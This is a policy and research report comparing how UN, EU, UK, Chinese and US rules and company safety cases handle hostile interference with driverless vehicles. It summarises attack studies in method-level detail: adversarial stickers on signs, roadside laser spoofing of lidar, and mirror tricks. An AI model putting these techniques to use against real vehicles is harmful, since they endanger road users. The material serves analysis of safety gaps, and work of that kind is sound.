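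- People can't see the laser pulses that a lidar unit registers as an obstacle, so a human driver would carry on along the empty road. A taxi that braked hard would again do worse.
- A careful driver would ignore a placard telling cars to turn into a closed street.
- A driver who found a cone on the bonnet would get out and remove it, which a driverless taxi can't do.

Comparing a taxi with a careful human driver is less useful when a forged sign is good enough to fool both. If somebody changed a 30 to a 50 on a wide road with no school, a careful driver new to the area might well drive at 50, and a taxi that did the same would be no worse. It also matters whether a company has to match the human driver in each situation or only on average. If only the average counts, a taxi that rarely hits anything could meet the requirement even if it is easy to fool with tape.

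Requiring cars to obey people who direct traffic also creates an opening for impostors. Under the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, the instructions of an authorised official take precedence over signs, signals and markings, and the official must be identifiable at a distance. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary on the wiki NewlyPossible, matches this official to the "road-safety agent" in the UN texts. A car that obeys a police officer's hand signals could also obey an impostor in a yellow jacket from a hardware shop. If it reads officers' signs too, it has to decide which handwritten signs to obey. Refusing all such instructions would protect against impostors but would break the traffic rules wherever an official was directing traffic at an accident scene.

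### Which attacks a manufacturer has to report

Which occurrences companies must report depends partly on a guidance document that is still in draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the May 2026 version explains the rules and includes reporting templates and thresholds, "without introducing new obligations". The guidance can therefore help companies interpret the duty to report, but it can't extend that duty to altered signs if the regulation doesn't cover them.

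The draft's description of reportable cybersecurity incidents included "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" and "ADS control channel manipulated". An ECU, or electronic control unit, is one of the car's computers. A proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs would replace the first phrase with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" and delete the second. It would also require reports to align with UN Regulation No. 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, where it applies.

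The new wording would make companies report earlier, because they could no longer wait until somebody had broken into a car. But it would also focus reporting more narrowly on the car's own computers. An intruder who changes a speed limit on the company's map server has arguably manipulated a control channel, but has less clearly threatened an ECU. The taped sign isn't reportable under either version, because the tape doesn't alter any computer in the car.

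The sign might be reportable as a performance problem instead. Another proposal for the guidance covers performance issues that amount to an unreasonable risk. It describes them as deviations, degradations or performance limitations that affect the system's ability to drive within its declared ODD, triggered by events that present an unreasonable risk or go beyond expected variability. A taxi that reaches 80 km/h outside a school because it follows any legible sign fits that description, and the company would have to report it even if it did not know who had put up the tape.

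However, the description applies only within the declared ODD. If the taxi company had written "signs free of tampering" into its ODD, it could argue that the drive past the school took place outside the ODD. The exclusion would then weaken the safety case and remove a reason to report the event. An approval authority therefore has good cause to question the exclusion before the cars go on the road.

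Attacks that make a car stop are even easier to miss. The draft rules require a report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN term for a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, pointed out in April 2026 that the text doesn't require a report when the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way. Suppose somebody puts a cone on a driverless taxi's bonnet and the taxi stops across the exit of a fire station. The taxi has reached a mitigated risk condition, as its designers intended, so this part of the rules requires no report even if the taxi blocks a fire engine. Another reporting category might still cover the event, for example if someone is hurt.

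None of the guidance is final. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN working party on automated vehicles sent a revised version to WP.29 in September 2026 for its November session. The revision may be adopted in March 2027. If nobody blocks Regulation 185, it will take effect some weeks before manufacturers have final guidance on what to report.

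### UN Regulation No. 155 and the painted sign

Many of these references to cybersecurity stem from *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes and the EU reprints in its Official Journal. A manufacturer must first get a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, its process for finding and treating cyber risks. It must then show, for each type of vehicle, that it has used the process properly.

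Regulation 155 defines cyber security as the condition in which road vehicles and their functions are protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. The camera that reads a road sign is such a component, though the sign is not, so whether the regulation covers a painted sign depends on whether deceiving the camera counts as a cyber threat.

The regulation's annex of threats gives some support for treating attacks on sensors as in scope. It lists the spoofing of messages by impersonation, with satellite navigation signals among the examples, so a radio transmitter that shifts a taxi's computed position is clearly in scope. It also lists manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox. Somebody puts the magnet near the sensor to make it give a false reading, without using a network, software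 or a stolen password. False laser returns are very similar, but use light instead of a magnetic field.

A painted sign differs from the magnet in two ways. The magnet causes the sensor to give a false reading of the gearbox, whereas the camera reads the painted number correctly. The annex also classifies the magnet as physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, but the person who paints the sign never touches the vehicle.

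A computed pattern of stickers is more of a borderline case. It makes the camera's software detect something that isn't there, so an authority could reasonably treat it as manipulated sensor information, even though the stickers are on public property.

On balance, Regulation 155 covers forged signals and tampered sensors, probably covers stickers designed to exploit one classifier, and probably doesn't cover an ordinary sign with incorrect information. But manufacturers must look beyond the annex and consider any other relevant risk and the vehicle's interactions with external systems, so an approval authority could ask about road signs. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can pass the assessment with a risk analysis that covers only the car's electronics.

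Regulation 155 also requires manufacturers to report to the authority at least once a year on what their monitoring has found, including new kinds of attack. Annual reports are useful for spotting trends, but some attacks, such as a strip of tape placed outside a school, need a response the same day.

### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU has had its own rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. The European Commission based them on type approval, so a national authority examines the manufacturer's evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. EU law separately requires new vehicles to meet Regulation 155, which covers intrusion. Only the manufacturer's analysis of hazards in the places where the vehicle will drive might cover an altered sign. The changes in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) concern automated valet parking and alignment with the UN's work,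 not altered signs. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system soon after the regulation is adopted.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UN texts make nearly the same comparison, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses when somebody tampers with a sign. The Act leaves the details of cybersecurity to authorisation requirements and technical rules that ministers make under the Act or through vehicle approval.

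The British scheme is clearer about who is responsible when a car is deceived. *Automated Driving Roles* describes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If a taxi speeds past a school because of tape on a sign, the regulator can take the matter up with that entity and may vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future failings, not to assign blame. An inspector could trace a crash to an altered sign and recommend a cross-check against a map, without first having to classify the tape as a cyberattack. The full authorisation scheme has not started, so nobody has tested any of this on a real case.

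China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers Levels 3 and 4 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the country's rules would build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

The detailed requirements help against attacks that make a car stop. A Level 3 car that can't hand control to its user must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Similar requirements apply to Level 4 cars. They apply whatever caused the stop, so an attacker who triggers one with a false obstacle should find it harder to block the whole street. They don't help when people surround the car, because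 it has no room to pull over. A separate mandatory standard on vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, covers intrusion.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard for automated driving is in force. The United States voted for the global regulation, but Sidley says the country "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own rules. In January 2026, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it would affect innovation. Members of the 1998 Agreement are expected to begin a domestic process after a vote like the one in June, and a member that decides it can't adopt the regulation sends WP.29 a written explanation.

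NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for a year of comments and proposed fifteen possible chapters, including one on safety cases and one on "behavioral competencies", the driving tasks a system should be able to handle. The titles include work zones, emergency responders and accessible design, but none mentions cybersecurity or interference. Cybersecurity was one of the twelve main topics in the agency's 2017 guidance. NHTSA could still address attackers in a chapter on safety cases or data, or leave them to its other documents.

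In its 2022 cybersecurity best practices, NHTSA explicitly advises manufacturers to consider manipulation of sensor signals, including satellite navigation spoofing, jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, blinding of cameras, and modification of road signs. NHTSA therefore treats the taped sign as a cybersecurity matter, whereas Regulation 155 probably doesn't cover it. The best practices are voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignored them might have trouble justifying that decision after a crash.

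NHTSA can also act after the event. It can seek a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 after the Jeep attack. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA would not learn from these reports about a taxi that misreads a sign altered with tape and drives past an empty crossing at 80 km/h without hitting anyone, even though the next taxi will make the same mistake.

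Congress may change the federal position. Representative Bob Latta introduced H.R. 7390, the SELF DRIVE Act, in February 2026. Sidley says the bill would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. If it did, the requirements for handling hostile acts would depend heavily on what NHTSA chose to include, and states would lose some of their power to require more.

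For now, the states decide who may run a driverless service. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public operation. Under its 2018 rules, a manufacturer had to certify before offering cars to the public that the cars met current industry standards for defending against cyberattacks, unauthorised intrusions and false vehicle control commands. The last phrase could matter for cars that read text. If a model obeys a placard that reads "turn left", the placard has worked as a false command, although the drafters were almost certainly thinking of electronic ones.

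*Automated Driving Roles* lists a safety case, reporting and plans for emergency responders among the current conditions for operating in California. An assessor there can therefore ask for an argument about altered signs, as under the UN rules. In 2025, California's motor vehicle department also proposed that companies report immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Those reports would include many cone incidents that count as successful stops under the UN text, because companies would report a stuck car even if it had stopped correctly.

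Texas requires less. A 2025 law makes companies get state authorisation before they carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver, and leaves much of the detail to the motor vehicle department's rules. The law mainly covers compliance with traffic law, recording equipment, insurance, safe stopping after a failure and plans for emergency responders, and doesn't specifically address attackers. Texas treats the automated system as the operator, but generally sends citations, including speeding tickets, to the vehicle's owner or the holder of the authorisation. A fine would therefore give the taxi company a small financial reason to notice the taped sign.

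### Coverage compared

In the table, "indirectly" means that a general duty, such as matching a careful driver or showing an absence of unreasonable risk, could cover physical manipulation even though the rules do not specifically address it.

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 | Network intrusion | Physical manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN GTR No. 26 | Adopted; each country decides whether to apply it | Yes | Indirectly |
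| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period runs to the end of January 2027 | Yes | Indirectly |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | In force | Yes | Partly: forged signals and tampered sensors, but probably not a painted sign |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Yes, with Regulation 155 | Indirectly |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted; full authorisation scheme not started | Left to detailed requirements | Indirectly |
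| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published; applies from July 2027 | Yes, with GB 44495-2024 | Indirectly, through its rules on stopping |
| NHTSA guidance | Voluntary; general guidance under revision | Yes, in the 2022 best practices | Yes for signs and sensors, in the 2022 best practices |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Bill introduced in February 2026 | Would depend largely on NHTSA | Would depend largely on NHTSA |
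| California permits | In force | Yes, under the 2018 certification | Indirectly, through the safety case |
| Texas authorisation | 2025 law, with detail in department rules | Not singled out in the law | Not singled out in the law |

The only entry that clearly names altered road signs is voluntary. A company can usually satisfy the binding rules without mentioning deliberately altered signs, unless an assessor raises the subject. The broad duties are still useful, because an assessor who does raise it can cite the careful-driver standard or the requirement that there be no unreasonable risk, and expect an answer. But two assessors applying the same regulation could reasonably ask for very different amounts of evidence.

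### Planned amendments to the UN rules

The UN group that drafted the two texts has begun a second phase, with at least two rounds of amendments and final proposals due by January 2029. The agenda for the first meeting of this phase, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, includes the safety of the intended functionality, the comparison with a careful driver, and in-service reporting. Altered signs would fit naturally under any of these items.

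Several proposals from October 2026 would help against attackers, although they are not about attacks. The European Commission wants manufacturers to have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and a sign altered with tape that misleads every passing taxi is a small-scale example. It also wants findings from the road to lead explicitly to corrective action and, where needed, a review of the approval. Britain has asked what a car should do when the remote support it expects isn't available, and the answer would apply whether the cause is a broken phone mast or a jammer.

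Japan notes that end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions, can cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. It also notes that investigators may struggle to reproduce the systems' behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. Relying less on maps could make tampering easier, because the stored map is one of the taxi's best defences against a taped sign. A company that drops the map to save money would need another check on the speed limit. Japan proposes to identify the issues and then discuss possible requirements for end-to-end systems before amending the text.

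## What companies' safety cases and filings say about hostile acts

Companies rarely publish a whole safety case. They publish the method they used to write it, its top few layers of claims, or a summary for regulators and customers. A reader who wants to know whether a company has thought about tape on a speed sign has to work from these, and can ask four questions of each document:

- Does the company name a hostile person, or only faults, mistakes and bad weather?
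- Does it treat physical manipulation separately from network intrusion?
- Does it make a claim and offer evidence, or only describe a process?
- What happens when somebody suspects an attack?

### Whether a hostile person appears

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gives a malicious actor gaining access to the vehicle as an example of a hazard. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the company's method and sorts hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot left by the placement of sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as getting too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards, which include the malicious actor, come from the service around the car.

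That person gets into the car, which someone taping a sign doesn't need to do. But the paper also has a diagram of how harm comes about, and its starting points include misuse, abuse and malicious attacks as well as ordinary driving conditions. The diagram is therefore broader than the chain in ISO 21448 and could include a taped sign.

Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, has a safety case framework with five principles, one of which is "resilient". Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) says that vehicles on public roads aren't isolated from malicious actors, and that the resilient principle covers "intentional misuse and abuse". Aurora's *Leading with Safety* also mentions outsiders who might compromise the technology through cyber attacks or malicious actions.

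Aurora's formal claim is narrower. Its framework page claims that the vehicle is acceptably safe in case of "reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events", so the claim covers a malicious act only if the act counts as one or the other. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* divides foreseeable misuse into usability errors and system design errors. Usability errors arise when a design doesn't match what its users expect or can do, for instance because they are tired. System design errors are flaws in the design itself. Putting tape on a sign is neither kind of error. The 2025 definition therefore gives good reason to doubt that Aurora's misuse work covers sabotage, although the 2021 explanation suggests it does.

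Gatik, which moves goods for retailers such as Walmart, says less in public. In an article, ULSE, which publishes UL 4600, quotes the company as calling that standard the ideal foundation for its safety case framework. The article's examples of questions for a safety case concern a sensor covered in mud, hazardous weather and a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly, and none involves a hostile person. UL 4600 does cover malicious physical acts, so a Gatik safety case that met the whole standard would have to address them. But a company can build on a standard without conforming to all of it, and the quotation doesn't show whether Gatik conforms fully.

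### Physical manipulation and network intrusion

Aurora has released the top four levels of its framework, and the wording of the lower claims is more revealing than the five principles. An article in a Chinese electronics magazine, 电子技术应用's *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021), reproduces them in English. The resilient principle splits into three branches:

- Harm during and after a collision.
- Reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes a claim about insider threats.
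- Cyber intrusion, which starts with an inventory of all assets and a threat analysis of each.

Aurora's safety case has separate claims about disloyal employees and hackers, but none about a stranger at the roadside. The inventory is unlikely to fill this gap, because a speed sign belongs to the highway authority and Aurora has no obvious reason to list it.

The taped sign might still come under the "proficient" principle, which covers normal driving. Its claims include that the sensors provide acceptably correct data, that the perception system is suitably robust, and that safety requirements deal with identified triggering events. An engineer who had already thought of tape could file it under any of these, but reading them would not bring tape to mind. The list is also old, and Aurora described it as a first version that would change, so the current internal claims may be different.

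According to the 2025 report, Aurora considers every functional area of its technology a potential target and uses the ODD as a core constraint when it looks for threats. In principle, that could include threats from the roadside, since an ODD describes roads as well as trucks. The protections described in the report all guard against intrusion: signed software, computers that start in a trusted state, secure messages to remote staff and tight limits on privileged access.

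Waymo doesn't draw a clear line either. Favarò and colleagues warn against assigning one standard to each group of hazards, because a security problem can come from the vehicle's architecture as well as from how the company runs its service. This is sensible, since false laser returns depend largely on which lidar a company buys, and the problem of a cone on the bonnet depends largely on how quickly it can send somebody to remove it. But the diagram links malicious attacks to ISO/SAE 21434 and general cybersecurity practice, and a team following that standard starts from the car's electronics.

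Another part of Waymo's method handles some hostile acts without needing to classify them. Favarò and colleagues distinguish between the road user who initiates a conflict by doing something surprising and the one who has to respond. If a driver brakes hard to provoke a crash, the driver is the initiator and the taxi is the responder. With a taped sign the roles are different, because the person who taped it is no longer there. To a child on the crossing, the taxi arriving at 80 km/h is the one doing something surprising, so an assessor could judge the taxi to be the initiator, which seems right.

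### Claims, evidence and process

Aurora says that a safety case needs two kinds of evidence. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence, such as an internal audit, shows that people produced the product evidence systematically and with enough review. The distinction is also useful for reading other companies' documents.

Almost all the evidence the companies publish about hostile acts concerns their processes. Aurora's 2025 report describes a threat assessment and risk analysis covering the truck and its supporting systems, with periodic assessments by outsiders, but gives no results from either. It also says that the testing company TÜV SÜD spent two months in 2024 auditing Aurora's safety management system and interviewed staff up to the chief executive. These disclosures are useful evidence of how Aurora manages safety, but they don't show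 how a truck responds to a forged sign.

Favarò and colleagues call theirs "a methods paper, not a results paper", so nobody should expect to find attack tests in it. The method does show where such tests would go. For behavioural hazards, Waymo's criteria for acceptable risk vary along five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the vehicle started the conflict or responded to it
- whether the criterion concerns obeying rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
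- whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state
- whether the criterion applies to single events or only to totals

None of these indicates whether someone created the situation on purpose. Distinguishing single events from totals matters most for sabotage, because an average can hide the effect of one road sign altered with tape. The method also assumes that the company can compile a sufficiently complete list of hazards, but a saboteur has reason to look for one the company missed.

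To decide whether its vehicles are ready for a new place or use, the company examines the results of all its safety methods in order and then applies engineering judgement, according to an earlier paper (Waymo, 2020). The paper's summary describes cybersecurity as a "robust process to identify, prioritize, and mitigate" threats, and the paper places it in the hardware layer, alongside sensors and computers. By 2023 the company was placing security concerns in all three groups of hazards.

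Waymo evaluates its driving software on three capabilities: avoiding crashes, completing trips without a driver and obeying the rules of the road. These evaluations would catch some manipulation, such as a cone placed on a taxi's bonnet, which stops it from completing its trip. A taxi that drives at 80 km/h because its camera misread a taped sign breaks the real speed limit, but it fails the evaluation only if the testers take the limit from the town's records rather than from what the camera read.

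Relevant evidence can also appear outside the security sections. Aurora says its own long-range lidar is designed to respond only to the signals it creates, and presents this as protection against sunlight and other vehicles' lidars. This should also make it harder to feed the sensor forged returns. However, Aurora doesn't report testing it against an attacker, and its trucks also carry conventional lidar.

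Aurora's map records speed limits, which gives a truck something to check a suspicious sign against. But Aurora can update the map when a truck meets an unexpected feature, such as a closed lane, and share the change with all its other vehicles. If nobody checked the report first, someone who faked a lane closure with stolen cones could affect trucks that never drove past them. An assessor should ask who approves these updates.

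### Responses to a suspected attack

Aurora gives the most detail about what happens during an attack. Its fault-handling system includes cybersecurity detection. If a detection warrants a response, the truck reacts as it would to a failed component and may stop in a minimal risk condition. Where possible, it drives to a preselected place off the highway instead of stopping on the shoulder. Remote specialists, whom Aurora trains to spot and escalate irregularities, may then clear it to continue.

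For physical interference, the closest equivalent is the response to a dirty sensor. The truck detects that the signal has degraded, sprays the lens with air and washer fluid, and pulls over if that doesn't work. It can respond this way to paint as well as mud, but not to a forged sign, which doesn't degrade the signal.

The older claims that 电子技术应用 reproduces show the same imbalance. Aurora claims to monitor for unusual behaviour, detect cyber intrusions, limit the harm while they are happening and make permanent corrections afterwards. For misuse, it claims only to design, implement and check countermeasures. If somebody found a new way to misuse a truck, the general claims about investigating anomalies would have to cover it.

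Waymo's nearest equivalent is also a general process, which collects safety concerns from employees, riders and the public and sends the difficult ones to a board of senior executives. A head teacher who noticed tape on the sign outside the school could report it this way, and how quickly Waymo responded would depend on who read the report.

The table gives the answers for the documents that describe a framework or a company's own practice.

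| Document | Hostile person named | Physical manipulation separate from intrusion | Claim and evidence | Response to a suspected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favarò and colleagues, on Waymo | Yes, someone who gains access to the vehicle | No | Method for making claims; no results | Not set out for attacks |
| Aurora's claims, from 电子技术应用 | Yes, insiders and intruders | Partly; no claim for an altered road | Claims; no evidence published with them | Yes, for intrusion |
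| Aurora, 2025 report | Yes, attackers on its systems | No | Mostly process | Yes; the truck may stop |
| Gatik, quoted by ULSE | No | No | Names UL 4600 as its foundation | No |

### Security in the public templates

A company without its own framework can start from a template, the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework. Wagner and Carlan published its first nine levels because they think safety should be a condition of deployment rather than a competitive advantage. The framework's top claim is that the autonomous driver is safe enough for its ODD. Three arguments support this claim: "Live It Right" covers the organisation, "Engineer It Right" covers the design, and "Operate It Right" covers what happens on the road.

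Wagner and Carlan write that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must discuss cybersecurity where it affects safety, but that their framework doesn't yet cover security assurance. They plan to add it using ISO/SAE 21434. A company that copied the framework as published would have no branch about attackers in its safety case. The planned addition would help with hackers, but might not cover physical attacks, such as those using tape.

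Hostile acts would fit most naturally under "Engineer It Right", since Wagner and Carlan match Aurora's resilient claim to their engineering argument. The template also attaches safety performance indicators to claims. These measurements show when a claim may have become false, so they would suit altered signs. For the taxi, one indicator could be how often the camera's reading differs from the stored speed limit. A sudden cluster of mismatches on one street would be a reason to inspect the signs there.

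Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), written for trials of self-driving vehicles in Britain, devotes more space to security. According to Wagner and Carlan, one of its three lines of argument covers threats by physical access as well as by electronic means. Zenzic's guidance for reviewers lists STRIDE, a software security checklist, among its abbreviations. Several STRIDE categories also apply to attacks on the road: false laser returns are spoofing, tape on a sign is tampering, and a cone on the bonnet is denial of service. However, "physical access" suggests that someone reaches the vehicle, so a reviewer would have to deliberately extend the idea to cover signs.

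### Comments on the draft UN regulation

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, didn't mention hostile acts or cybersecurity when NHTSA asked for views on the draft global regulation. Its main concern was that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and it asked for independent assessment. It also wanted incident reports to state whether a vehicle had left its ODD, whether it had entered a minimal risk condition and whether remote staff had helped. Those details would make deliberate interference easier to find, since ten unexplained stops at one junction are more suspicious than ten spread across a city.

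The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and autonomous vehicle developers, supported adopting the regulation internationally but objected to many of its details. It called the rule that a system "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, citing obscured sensors, unpredictable road users, events beyond anyone's control and the physical limits on stopping. It didn't mention malicious drivers or pedestrians there, though they would have supported its objection. Cybersecurity came up in a question about how the regulation would fit with existing and proposed American standards.

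The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also complained that manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many are enough, which it said creates an infinite test space. The complaint is fair, but if NHTSA replaced the phrase with a fixed list of scenarios, companies could ignore tampering unless the list included it.

Neither set of comments shows what companies do about attackers, because people answering a consultation write about the parts of a draft they want to change.

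### Confidentiality and silence

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants safety cases kept confidential because they reveal design choices and test methods that took years to develop, and because a plaintiff in an American court could obtain a company's safety analysis and use it as an admission. It asks for confidentiality agreements with everyone who reviews a safety case, and for redacted public versions where appropriate.

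Another reason to withhold security details is that a list of the signs a camera misreads would help people fool it with tape. This justifies hiding particular weaknesses and the thresholds that trigger an alarm, but not whether the company makes any claim about altered signs, since an attacker learns almost nothing from that.

In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, Beuse and Lieu (2023) argue that every company developing autonomous-vehicle technology should openly share its safety case. Nat Beuse, Uber's former safety head, had by then moved to Aurora. Both oppose making safety cases compulsory because they fear that companies would then write them to satisfy an inspector. A full case may contain thousands of pieces of evidence, so they say readers need a report that explains how the pieces fit together, but such a report inevitably leaves things out.

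An omission is stronger evidence that a company hasn't done some work if the company would probably have mentioned that work. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has analysed altered signs. If only one in five companies that had done so would mention it in a short brochure, its absence from the brochure lowers the estimate only to about 44%. If nine in ten would mention it in a detailed list of claims, its absence from the list lowers the estimate to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the omission from Aurora's list of claims, which is detailed enough to include insider threats, is stronger evidence than the omission from an article that quotes Gatik.

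On this scale, exemption petitions are close to brochures. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company has had to seek exemptions from federal standards written for cars with manual controls. Such a petition must justify departing from those standards, but it could be complete without discussing who might tamper with the road.

Aurora divides foreseeable misuse into usability errors and design errors. An explicit definition that omits sabotage is stronger evidence than silence, and a reader can fairly conclude that sabotage comes under another heading or none. The next step is to ask the company which. It could answer in a sentence, for example that it has tested its trucks against altered speed signs on a closed track and that an outside assessor has seen the results, without revealing which signs misled the trucks.

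## Evidence from attack experiments and interference on public roads

A company that leaves tampering out of its safety case assumes that people can't easily make its cars fail by changing what the cars sense, or that hardly anyone will try. Security researchers have tested the first assumption for years, mostly on closed roads and in simulators. Police reports and local news give some idea of who tries and how.

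### Stickers on traffic signs

In 2018, researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign and caused an image classifier to misidentify it as a speed limit sign. The classifier was a research model and nobody tried the stickers on a commercial vehicle, though the experiment became the standard example of how to fool a self-driving car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first physical attack to succeed against a commercial system. Speed limit signs with changes designed to be hard for people to notice consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving.

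A result from one car is weak evidence about others. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the software, including the 2018 attack. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team designed the stickers using two publicly available detection models and hoped they would also work on the cars. Each car approached the sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit on the car park roof where the tests took place.

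One of the cars recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. These five pairings of car and sign, tested with three attacks and two research models, gave 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times. The stickers hid the stop sign from one car every time in two combinations, and never hid the sign in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies' tests on research models other than the ones the attacks were designed for.

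The published rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The 2018 stickers had a rate of only 18.9% in that kind of test, but they were one of the two attacks that succeeded. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car with it.

Three runs are enough to rule out an attack that nearly always works, but an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Such an attack matters if it uses stickers, because they stay on the sign and could affect any car that passes. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the American cars sold in 2023 with sign recognition. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, including one that they didn't test, as if it behaved like the tested models.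 The tested cars were also consumer models with driver assistance, whereas a driverless taxi has more sensors and usually a detailed map.

### Memory for signs

Wang and colleagues think the failures occurred partly because many cars keep detected signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for between one and three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after it disappears from view, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

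An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed during the whole approach, because one good look is enough for the car to store it. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and the attack works in stretch i with probability fᵢ. Then

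P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

If an approach is divided into five stretches and the attack works half the time in each, a sign stays hidden throughout in 3% of approaches and a false sign appears at least once in 97%. Averaging the results over the whole approach would give 50% for both. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which is doubtful for a sticker that looks much the same from 20 metres as from 15, so the real gap between the two rates is probably smaller.

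Wang and colleagues used these formulas to rescore older attacks. The 2018 attack's success rate fell from 57% to 7% against the model it was designed for. They also tested a hiding attack and a false-sign attack from another study on models those attacks weren't designed for. The rescored success rates were 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for making one appear.

So the 28 failures are reassuring about hidden stop signs, but they are almost no evidence about the taped speed sign outside the school. The tape makes a wrong sign appear, and a car that remembers signs has to read it only once for the attack to work. The taxi's protection against this attack is a second source for the speed limit, and Wang and colleagues didn't design their tests to measure that protection.

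### Laser attacks at driving speed

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed physical experiments on lidar attacks from before 2025 and found that none matched real driving conditions. No target approached at more than 5 km/h, and no attacker was more than 15 metres away. Their own experiment, presented at a security conference in 2025, used a roadside laser that aimed itself at a car's roof-mounted lidar from up to 110 metres. The car drove along a private road at 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed, towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane.

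At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the car's braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Within 20 metres, it hid the pedestrian 85% of the time.

Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting, which checks the spacing of returning pulses to confirm that the lidar sent them. Sato and colleagues adapted their attack to one of these sensors and, at 60 km/h, hid the pedestrian every time at distances beyond 40 metres. Between 30 and 40 metres, the attack succeeded in 87% of cases, and it made a visible difference because the detection software found the pedestrian about half the time without it. Between 20 and 30 metres, the attack succeeded in 50% of cases, but the software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without it, so the attack made no visible difference at that range.

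The team could also make the lidar detect a wall in front of the car by adding about 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 metres. This worked on an older lidar that scans in a predictable pattern. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses, which prevents this attack.

All of these runs measured what the software detected. To test how a car would respond, Sato and colleagues used a small test vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under attack. This is good evidence that a hidden obstacle can lead to a crash, but the test used a research vehicle at walking pace, and a commercial robotaxi would normally also have cameras and radar covering the same stretch of road.

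The attack requires specialised optics and some knowledge of the target's sensor, which limits who could carry it out. The tests also assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. A company could reasonably argue that few people would go to such trouble.

### Mirrors

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) produced false lidar readings with about $60 worth of ordinary mirrors and no electronics. A lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, on the assumption that the pulse travelled in a straight line. If the pulse bounces off a mirror 6 metres away and hits something 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar records an obstacle 10 metres away, behind the mirror, where there is nothing. The reflected object can be the car itself as it turns a corner.

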